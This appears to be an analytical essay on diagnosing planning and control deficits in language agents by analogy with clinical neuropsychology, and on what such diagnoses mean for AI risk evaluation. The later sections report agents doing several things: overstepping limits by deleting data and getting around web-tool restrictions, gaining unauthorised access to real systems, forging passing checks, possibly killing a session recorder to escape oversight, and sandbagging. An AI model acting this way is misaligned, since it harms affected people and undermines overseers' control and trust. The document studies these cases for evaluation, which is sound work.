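dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, compared two supports by adding them. Their agent worked through elementary science tasks in a text game called ScienceWorld. A small, fast model proposed actions, and a slower model with seven billion parameters made plans when the fast one got into trouble.

The memory module stored short records of notable moments, such as a near success, and supplied relevant ones when the agent failed or needed a plan. The researchers first filled it using 60 practice episodes. The control module compared each action with the list of actions possible at that moment, then repaired or discarded invalid ones. If the agent seemed stuck, the control module could also call a critic, up to three times per episode. Each version of the agent played up to 271 episodes across 30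 tasks.

| Supports | Mean score | Success rate | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.67 | 23.99% | 24.48 |
| Memory | 53.83 | 26.94% | 24.03 |
| Control | 64.33 | 41.33% | 19.76 |
| Both | 64.62 | 43.17% | 19.33 |

dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that control during execution was the main bottleneck, and the figures support this for their agent. They also conclude that memory is most useful once control has stabilised the agent. The overall scores do not support that. To check, we can compare what memory adds with control in place and what it adds without:

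interaction = (both − control) − (memory − neither)

This gives (64.62 − 64.33) − (53.83 − 51.67) = 0.29 − 2.16 = −1.87. A positive result would mean that memory helps more when the agent also has control, but this one is slightly negative. The result is positive only for the longest tasks, where memory lowered the score by about three points without control and made almost no difference with it. On those tasks, control seems to have kept memory from lowering the score without making it useful.

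"Control" may also be the wrong name for what helped. The module discarded about 20 actions per episode but called the critic only 1.35 times. Most of the discarded actions were ones the game would not have accepted at that moment. An agent may propose such actions because it lacks information about which commands the game accepts. That is an interface problem, and an investigator should rule it out before considering a deficit in executive control. The critic is closer to executive control, but when the researchers raised the limit on critic calls from three per episode to six, the score fell from 64.33 to 52.95, barely above the agent with no supports.

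The study can't show a dissociation, because it measures performance with a single score. If the tasks required little memory of earlier episodes, any memory support would look unimportant. Separate measures would help, such as how often the agent reuses a fact from an earlier episode and how often it repeats a failed action. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, which may be limited by something else.

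### Training and reminders for patients

Clinicians have used randomised trials to test supports for executive problems. One such support, Goal Management Training, teaches patients to stop regularly and check what they are trying to do. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* (Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues, 2013) describes it as learning an algorithm for dividing daily tasks into steps.

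*A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* summarises a trial by Tornås and colleagues in adults with long-standing brain injuries. They gave the training to 33 patients, while 37 others attended educational lectures. From the fourth session, text messages reading "STOP" reminded participants to use what they had learned. The trained patients improved on tasks requiring control of attention and reported fewer executive problems, with the strongest effects six months later. The programme also included a session on regulating emotions, so we can't tell from the trial how much the goal routine or the text messages contributed.

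The results are not always this good. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions for people living with HIV with cognitive impairment* describes a small study in which the training produced no significant change on cognitive measures. Participants who attended most of the sessions did report that their thinking had improved, but this may be because they expected so many hours of training to help.

A good control group deals with part of this problem. In *Rehabilitation of executive function in chronic paediatric brain injury*, 38 children received a version of the training and 38 took an educational programme with the same number of sessions and the same telephone counselling, so any difference between the groups is unlikely to come from extra attention. The equivalent control for an agent is neutral text of the same length. It was needed in the experiments on restoring lost information for the same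 reason.

*Memory rehabilitation*, a review, explains that external aids reduce the demands on memory by storing information outside the person. One such aid is NeuroPage, a pager that sends reminders without trying to train the patient. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* describes a randomised trial, mainly in people with brain injuries, in which NeuroPage's prompts significantly reduced failures of memory and planning. Phones can now send such reminders too. In *AppReminders*, Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues (2023) randomised 29 people with brain injuries to one of two reminder apps to test whether a full trial would be feasible.

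Builders give agents similar supports, but most of them could relieve several different faults.

| Support for an agent | Similar help for a patient | What it supplies | Faults it could relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The steps learned in Goal Management Training | An order of work and a record of progress | Poor planning, lost memory, misjudged progress |
| Critic | A carer who points out mistakes | A second opinion | Poor monitoring, loops, ignorance of a fact the critic knows |
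| Minimap | Labels on doors and arrows around the house | Position and places already explored | Poor sight, lost memory, too little exploration |
| Timed reminder | NeuroPage | A cue at the right moment | Forgotten instructions, failed prospective memory |

Checklists are only partly comparable to Goal Management Training. A patient can learn the routine and still use it months later, whereas an agent with fixed weights benefits from a checklist only while the harness supplies it.

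### What an improvement proves

Suppose a patient begins to take their tablets on time after getting a pager. They may have forgotten about the tablets altogether, remembered them at breakfast but not at noon, or been unable to organise their day. The pager would help in each case, and it would help a busy healthy person too. The improvement therefore proves that the pager compensated for whatever was going wrong, but not that the clinician's diagnosis was correct.

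The same is true of agents. The adaptive prompt in Ye's tool-switching test was designed to reduce perseveration, but GPT-5.5, which had hardly perseverated, gained the most from it.

A diagnosis is more convincing when the investigator correctly predicts what a support will leave unchanged. If an agent has poor prospective memory, a bare alarm should help it with postponed tasks but make little difference to immediate ones, and a map should help with neither. If the map helps as much as the alarm, the agent may simply have benefited from extra text or an extra pause. The failures should also return when the investigator removes the alarm. Even this pattern shows only that the agent needs a cue at the right moment, which fits a failure of prospective memory but could have more than one cause inside the model.

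If a support doesn't help, that is weak evidence against the diagnosis, because the agent may not have read the checklist or the critic may have been wrong.

### When the model and the harness change together

In published Pokémon runs, builders have usually changed several things at once. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) object in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the early runs did not separate the model's abilities from those of the harness. They describe each system by how it represents the game, its tools, memory and feedback, and whether the model was trained for the task.

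They then ran five models in the same harness up to the first gym of Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. Because the harness was the same, the gap must come from the models themselves or from how well each one suited the harness.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. With only direct calls to the model, agents wandered, repeated failed actions and made almost no progress. In general-purpose coding harnesses, they often made false assumptions about how far they had got. The same models succeeded in the Pokémon harness, although someone who had seen only the coding-harness runs might have diagnosed poor monitoring. The Pokémon harness added pathfinding, knowledge lookup, and helper agents for battles, gym puzzles, reflection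 and checking objectives. One of these probably corrected the false assumptions, but the comparison can't show which.

#### Claude and Gemini

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* calls the Claude livestream the best test of underlying progress because similar projects give their models much more help. Changes to the harness weaken that argument. The developer gave Opus 4.7 new tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and had also removed supports over time. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* mentions a critic that tried to keep the agent from getting stuck, hints for interpreting the picture, and general advice in the prompt.

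Opus 4.6 stalled in the old harness, and Opus 4.7 won in the new one. Separating the effects of the model and the harness would require running Opus 4.6 in the new harness and Opus 4.7 in the old one, and nobody seems to have done these long, expensive runs. Comparing step counts wouldn't separate them either, because one step of Opus 4.7 could contain many more button presses than one step of Opus 4.6. One commenter suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

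The trajectory can provide some of the missing evidence. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road without zooming in, so the zoom tool can't explain why it recognised them. The stored screenshots helped at least once. The agent mistook a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, for a shop and walked past it, then corrected itself after consulting a saved picture. According to the post, though, the screenshots probably didn't determine the outcome of the run.

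Success after a removal is easier to interpret. In early 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without its minimap, its ready-made helpers for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, or its precomputed data on walkable tiles. Several supports were removed at once, but the agent still won, so it can't have needed any of them. It was still allowed to write its own pathfinding programs, so it may have rebuilt one of the supports. If it had failed, the investigator would have had to restore the supports one by one to find out which it needed.

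#### Jev and its guide

Jev, the decision model that won Pokémon Red with coaching from Claude Opus 5, shows how much an agent can depend on supports. Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, on the developer's website, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The remark leads into an advertisement for the developer's product, which guides people through software, but it is still an admission that the route came from outside the model.

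The win shows that the whole arrangement can finish the game, but it is weak evidence that Jev can plan, keep to a goal and get itself out of loops. The guide may have done most of the planning, and the coach, Opus 5, at least some of the rescuing. Jev resembles a patient who cooks a good dinner while a carer reads out each step. An investigator could learn more by removing the guide and keeping the coach, then doing the reverse. If Jev loses its way without the guide but still gets out of dead ends, and gets stuck without the coach but still keeps to the route, the two supports were helping with different problems.

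#### Changing only the game

A guide can also be inside the model, since most models that play Pokémon have memorised walkthroughs. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tried to remove that support. qingze kept the harness and the model, Claude Fable 5, from the FireRed run but switched to a fan-made version of the game released in January 2026, which the model could not have memorised in the same way. This isolates the effect of memorisation much better than changing both the model and the harness. But the new game may also be harder, and the agent played it in a Chinese translation. Giving the agent a written walkthrough of the new game in half of the runs would restore the missing support without changing the difficulty or the language.

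## Using the diagnosis in risk evaluation

Deficits in planning and control can make an agent either less or more dangerous. They limit what it can do, since an agent that spends four days walking around a gym would probably also get stuck partway through a long cyberattack. They can also cause harm directly, as when an agent that is short of disk space deletes a directory without checking what is in it. An evaluator has to consider both effects, because fixing a deficit can make such accidents less likely while making the agent more capable of carrying out an attack.

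### Deficits that keep an agent from doing harm

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether such a model could cause a catastrophe by tampering with the systems of an organisation that uses it, and concludes that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the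 report.

If limited capabilities are the main reason for calling a model safe, that judgment depends on what the limits are and how long they will last. They can disappear quickly. Suppose a harmful plan has five stages, and an agent completes each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole plan in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its runs. Now suppose most of the failures were loops, and someone finds a prompt that gets the agent out of them, raising the success rate for each stage to 90%. The agent then completes the plan in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its runs.

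| Success at each stage | Whole plan succeeds | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at all five | 8% | 55% |
| 90% at one, 60% at the other four | 12% | 71% |
| 90% at all five | 59% | over 99.9% |

The diagnosis matters because, as the middle row shows, fixing a deficit that affects every stage makes success more than seven times as likely, while fixing one that affects a single stage hardly changes the result. The last column shows that a success rate as low as 8% offers little protection if the agent can retry unnoticed. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, since real stages are seldom independent.

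### Whether someone can remove the deficit

A deficit is a poor safeguard if a sentence in the prompt can correct it. In Ye's tool-switching test, GPT-5.5 and MiMo scored almost the same with the usual prompt, but the adaptive prompt greatly raised GPT-5.5's score and left MiMo's nearly unchanged. An evaluator who used only the usual prompt might have concluded that both models had the same limit.

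People can also remove a deficit without meaning to. In another experiment, Ye gave agents several groups of tools for investigating software faults or managing cloud storage, and varied only whether the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service or as rival providers. When the groups were described as rivals, DeepSeek's score on the software faults rose from 0.02 to 0.26, and GPT-5.5 went from calling all five storage groups on every turn to calling about one. Gemini also narrowed its choice, but it settled on a group that didn't work, so its score stayed near zero. The low scores with the single-service descriptions were partly unfair, because an agent has good reason to call every tool if each one seems to return different information. Still, a builder could easily rewrite tool descriptions this way for unrelated reasons and never learn that the agent had become better at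 long tasks.

Some deficits need more than a new prompt. Pokémon agents that wandered in a bare harness made progress once they had pathfinding and helper agents. Other faults go away only with a new model. Fixing a deficit can also add risk. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that can't hold a goal for long is also bad at sustained deception, so fixing goal drift could make it better at deceiving.

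An evaluator should test an agent both with and without supports. Testing without them shows how the agent is likely to behave in a plain harness, while testing with them comes closer to showing what a determined user could get it to do. The diagnosis helps the evaluator choose supports. For example, if an agent loses its place in long plans, the evaluator should try giving it a checklist before concluding that it can't carry out long plans.

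Testing a model with good supports still doesn't establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that these tests had not established an upper bound on its capabilities. A human partner could help with both problems by rewriting the instructions and choosing the measure of success. Running the same tasks with that help would show how much of the limit applies only when the model works alone.

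Conclusions about limits also go out of date. Anthropic's report covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared more than three months later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment. A statement such as "the agent can't recover from a broken tool" should therefore come with a date, a model version and a description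 of the harness.

### Whether the deficit is genuine

All of this assumes the agent was trying. Clinicians can't assume that of everyone they test, since someone claiming compensation after an accident may exaggerate a memory problem. So they use performance validity tests, which look hard but which most people with real impairments can pass.

In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one paired with a new drawing and picks the one they saw before. The examiner repeats the procedure and usually becomes suspicious if the second score is below 45. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses should get about 25 right, and has about a 1.6% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A person who scores that low has probably recognised many of the drawings and avoided them.

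Scores between those two levels are harder to interpret. The person may be feigning, in pain, uninterested or severely demented. A failed validity test means that the examiner can't trust the other scores from that session. It does not prove that the person meant to deceive, or that they are healthy, because people with real injuries sometimes exaggerate them.

Evaluators can look for similar signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. A model that scores well below chance on multiple-choice questions must have some information about the right answers, though a misread answer format could produce the same score. It is also suspicious if a model fails easy items but passes harder ones of the same kind, or if it solves a problem during ordinary programming but fails when the same problem appears under a heading about dangerous capabilities.

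Evaluators have some advantages over clinicians. They can restart a model from the same point and change only the apparent consequences of the result. They can also train a copy on a few correct answers. If the copy improves far more than so few examples could have taught it, the original probably had the ability already.

A model may be much better than a person at feigning impairment. People often get caught because they don't know how real patients perform and overdo it. A model may have been trained on the research on validity tests and could aim for a believable score. Clinicians also derive their cut-offs from patients, but evaluators have no large group of genuinely impaired models to use for comparison.

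A model can make little effort without feigning a deficit. Claude Fable 5.2 did badly on the vending machine benchmark partly because it suspected a test, but there was no sign that it was trying to look weak. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, which makes any comparison between tests and ordinary work less certain. An evaluator who relies on a deficit as a safeguard should at least report which checks for effort the model passed.

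### Harm in runs that passed

A deficit can do harm even when the agent completes its task. Rahman and colleagues checked their 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, using a language model to judge each candidate action in light of the whole trajectory. Their main judge flagged 65 actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. The tasks required none of these actions. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and 75% of the actions were irreversible.

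One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Many of the other cases also happened late in long runs, when the context window was filling up and the agent removed files or freed resources to keep going.

Of the roughly 1,150 runs that the benchmarks scored as solved, between 3 and 14 contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. That is a rate of roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. If that rate held in ordinary use, a company whose agents solved a thousand tasks a week would have between 3 and 12 such accidents each week among the tasks counted as solved.

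This estimate is rough. Models are weak judges of long trajectories, and most of the agents used models from 2025. The search method is also a little unclear. In the methods section, a keyword scan proposes candidates for the judge, but according to the results, such a scan alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions. The terminal agents also worked in sandboxes, where they may have had less reason to be careful than on somebody's laptop.

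Some agents fabricated success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Rahman and colleagues saw this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check would expose it. They do not report how many of the runs they audited were affected.

The audit also shows that labelling mistakes in the usual way is not enough for a risk evaluation, because 54% of the unsafe actions were labelled as correct steps. A step is labelled correct if it moves the task towards a solution, and deleting somebody's data can do that. Evaluators therefore need to record hazards separately from mistakes.

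### Carelessness, neglect or competent pursuit of the task

In another run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent killed the process that was recording its session. It may have needed memory and carelessly stopped a process without checking what it was for. Or it may have known that the process was recording it, which would make this an attempt to escape oversight. The agent didn't acknowledge the risk, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because an agent can know about a risk and not mention it.

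An investigator could restart the run several times, varying whether the agent has enough memory and whether process names reveal their purpose. A careless agent should kill the recorder only when memory is short, and should spare it when the name makes its purpose obvious. If the agent kills the recorder more often when the name reveals its purpose, escape from oversight becomes the better explanation.

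The same question arises for actions outside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

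At least three diagnoses are possible. Disinhibition is a failure to hold back an action that a person would normally suppress, and is common after damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes. Goal neglect would mean that the model understood the restriction but failed to act on it. A third possibility is that the model's control was intact and it competently put its task ahead of the restriction.

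| Diagnosis | When the action should occur | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Whenever the means are at hand, even if the action doesn't help the task | A forced pause before acting |
| Goal neglect | When the agent is busy, whether or not the restriction stands in its way | A reminder of the restriction just before the action |
| Competent goal pursuit | When the restriction blocks the task | A permitted way to finish the task |

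Competent pursuit fits most of these cases best. Using a link shortener requires the model to detect that its tool refuses an address, work out why, and find another route to the same page. Disinhibited patients tend to act on whatever is in front of them, and patients who neglect a rule behave as if it did not exist. The model instead treated the limit as an obstacle. It also changed its method when the old one stopped working, which the perseverating agents in Ye's test failed to do.

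The diagnosis is less clear for the sensitive form. A model that fills in a form just because it is on the page would resemble the patient who deals cards because a pack is on the table. But the model may instead have inferred that the site was part of the test, or that submitting the form was its task.

An investigator has to rule out such misunderstandings first. A model may treat a limit in a fetching tool as a technical fault and work around it, as programmers routinely do. If nobody told the model that the limit was a rule, working around it was not neglect. Restarting the run with an explicit prohibition would show whether a misunderstanding caused the failure.

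Anthropic's more serious incidents need the same care. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The false belief it got from the testers is a strong alternative explanation to any diagnosis of the model. That explanation is weaker for the test described in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), because the UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

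Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault is an executive deficit. If anything, a model that does harm in pursuit of a narrow task holds on to its goal too firmly.

### What a wrong label would cost

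An evaluator who mistakes competent pursuit of a misaligned goal for a deficit is likely to try improving the agent's planning, memory and monitoring, which could make it better at getting around restrictions. The evaluator would also expect the problem to fade as models improve, when it might well grow. The opposite mistake is usually less harmful, but a company that treats a misread instruction as a misaligned goal may retrain a model that only needed clearer instructions, and frequent false alarms make people less likely to believe a real one.

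Public statements can contain the same error. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the matter "could have been handled better". The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, and the false briefing may explain part of what it did there. Ruling out a fault in the model would have required an experiment, such as giving it the same task with a correct briefing.

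Evaluators can describe an incident before they decide on its cause. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. This is more informative than a single label, but to score overreach, evaluators must still decide part of the cause, which is whether the agent knew it was going beyond the user's intent. An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment without realising it would score low on overreach, however much damage it did.

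### Incoherent failures and systematic ones

Some researchers expect that capable models will fail mostly through confusion, and only rarely by pursuing a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when the answers are averaged, and variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

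incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0 for incoherence, and a model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. The tests included science questions, software repair and safety questions, and used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings but not all. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

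The finding about length is relevant to long-running agents, but the measure doesn't distinguish deficits from intentions. An agent that can't see a floor switch fails in the same way every time, so its failure counts as systematic even though the agent isn't pursuing a wrong goal. Perseveration would often count as systematic too. As a model becomes more capable, it can also become safer but more incoherent. If its squared bias falls from 0.08 to 0.01 and its variance rises from 0.02 to 0.03, its incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, but its total error falls by more than half.

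Rare misconduct causes the opposite problem. Suppose an evaluator scores a run 1 if the agent takes an unsanctioned action and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent takes one in a fraction *q* of its runs. The total squared error is *q* and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so incoherence is 1 − *q*. In the security institute's test, where this happened in nine of 43 runs, incoherence is 79%. The misconduct counts as mostly incoherent even if the model carefully planned all nine actions, because the measure describes consistency between runs. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model pursued a goal within a run has to read the trajectory and vary the obstacles the agent faced.

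### A template for reporting a diagnosis

An evaluator can put all this into a short report with eight entries. The example uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Ye's test, because its record is unusually complete.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What the agent did and how often, without a clinical term | Left out the working tools on 36% of turns after a change to group C |
| Rival causes excluded | Each cause tested, and those still open | Lost history excluded, unclear error messages partly excluded; copying its own history and C's earlier failures still open |
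| Construct | The narrowest term that fits | Perseveration on a set of tools |
| Level of transfer | Descriptive, functional, mechanistic or predictive | Descriptive, with limited functional evidence |
| Supports present | Model version, harness, prompt, tools and memory | Standard prompt and full history, with no compaction |
| Effect of supports | Results with and without each one | Adaptive prompt raised the score from 0.38 to 0.74 and cut the omissions to zero |
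| Hazard | What the deficit prevents and what harm it can do | May stall long jobs, but a prompt largely removes this limit; may send out wrong meeting times |
| Date for retesting | A date, and any change that should bring it forward | 1 March 2027, or the next change of model or harness |

The hazard entry needs to say both that DeepSeek stalls when a tool breaks and that one paragraph of instructions removes most of the stalling. Someone who reads only the first fact might count the stall as a safeguard. The example comes from simulated tools, so the hazard is a forecast that someone still has to check in ordinary work.

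The retest date in the example is about three months away, at the short end of the three to six months Anthropic leaves between its own risk reports. An evaluator who has not tested a rival cause or a support should write "not tested" in that entry, because readers will take a blank to mean that nothing was found.
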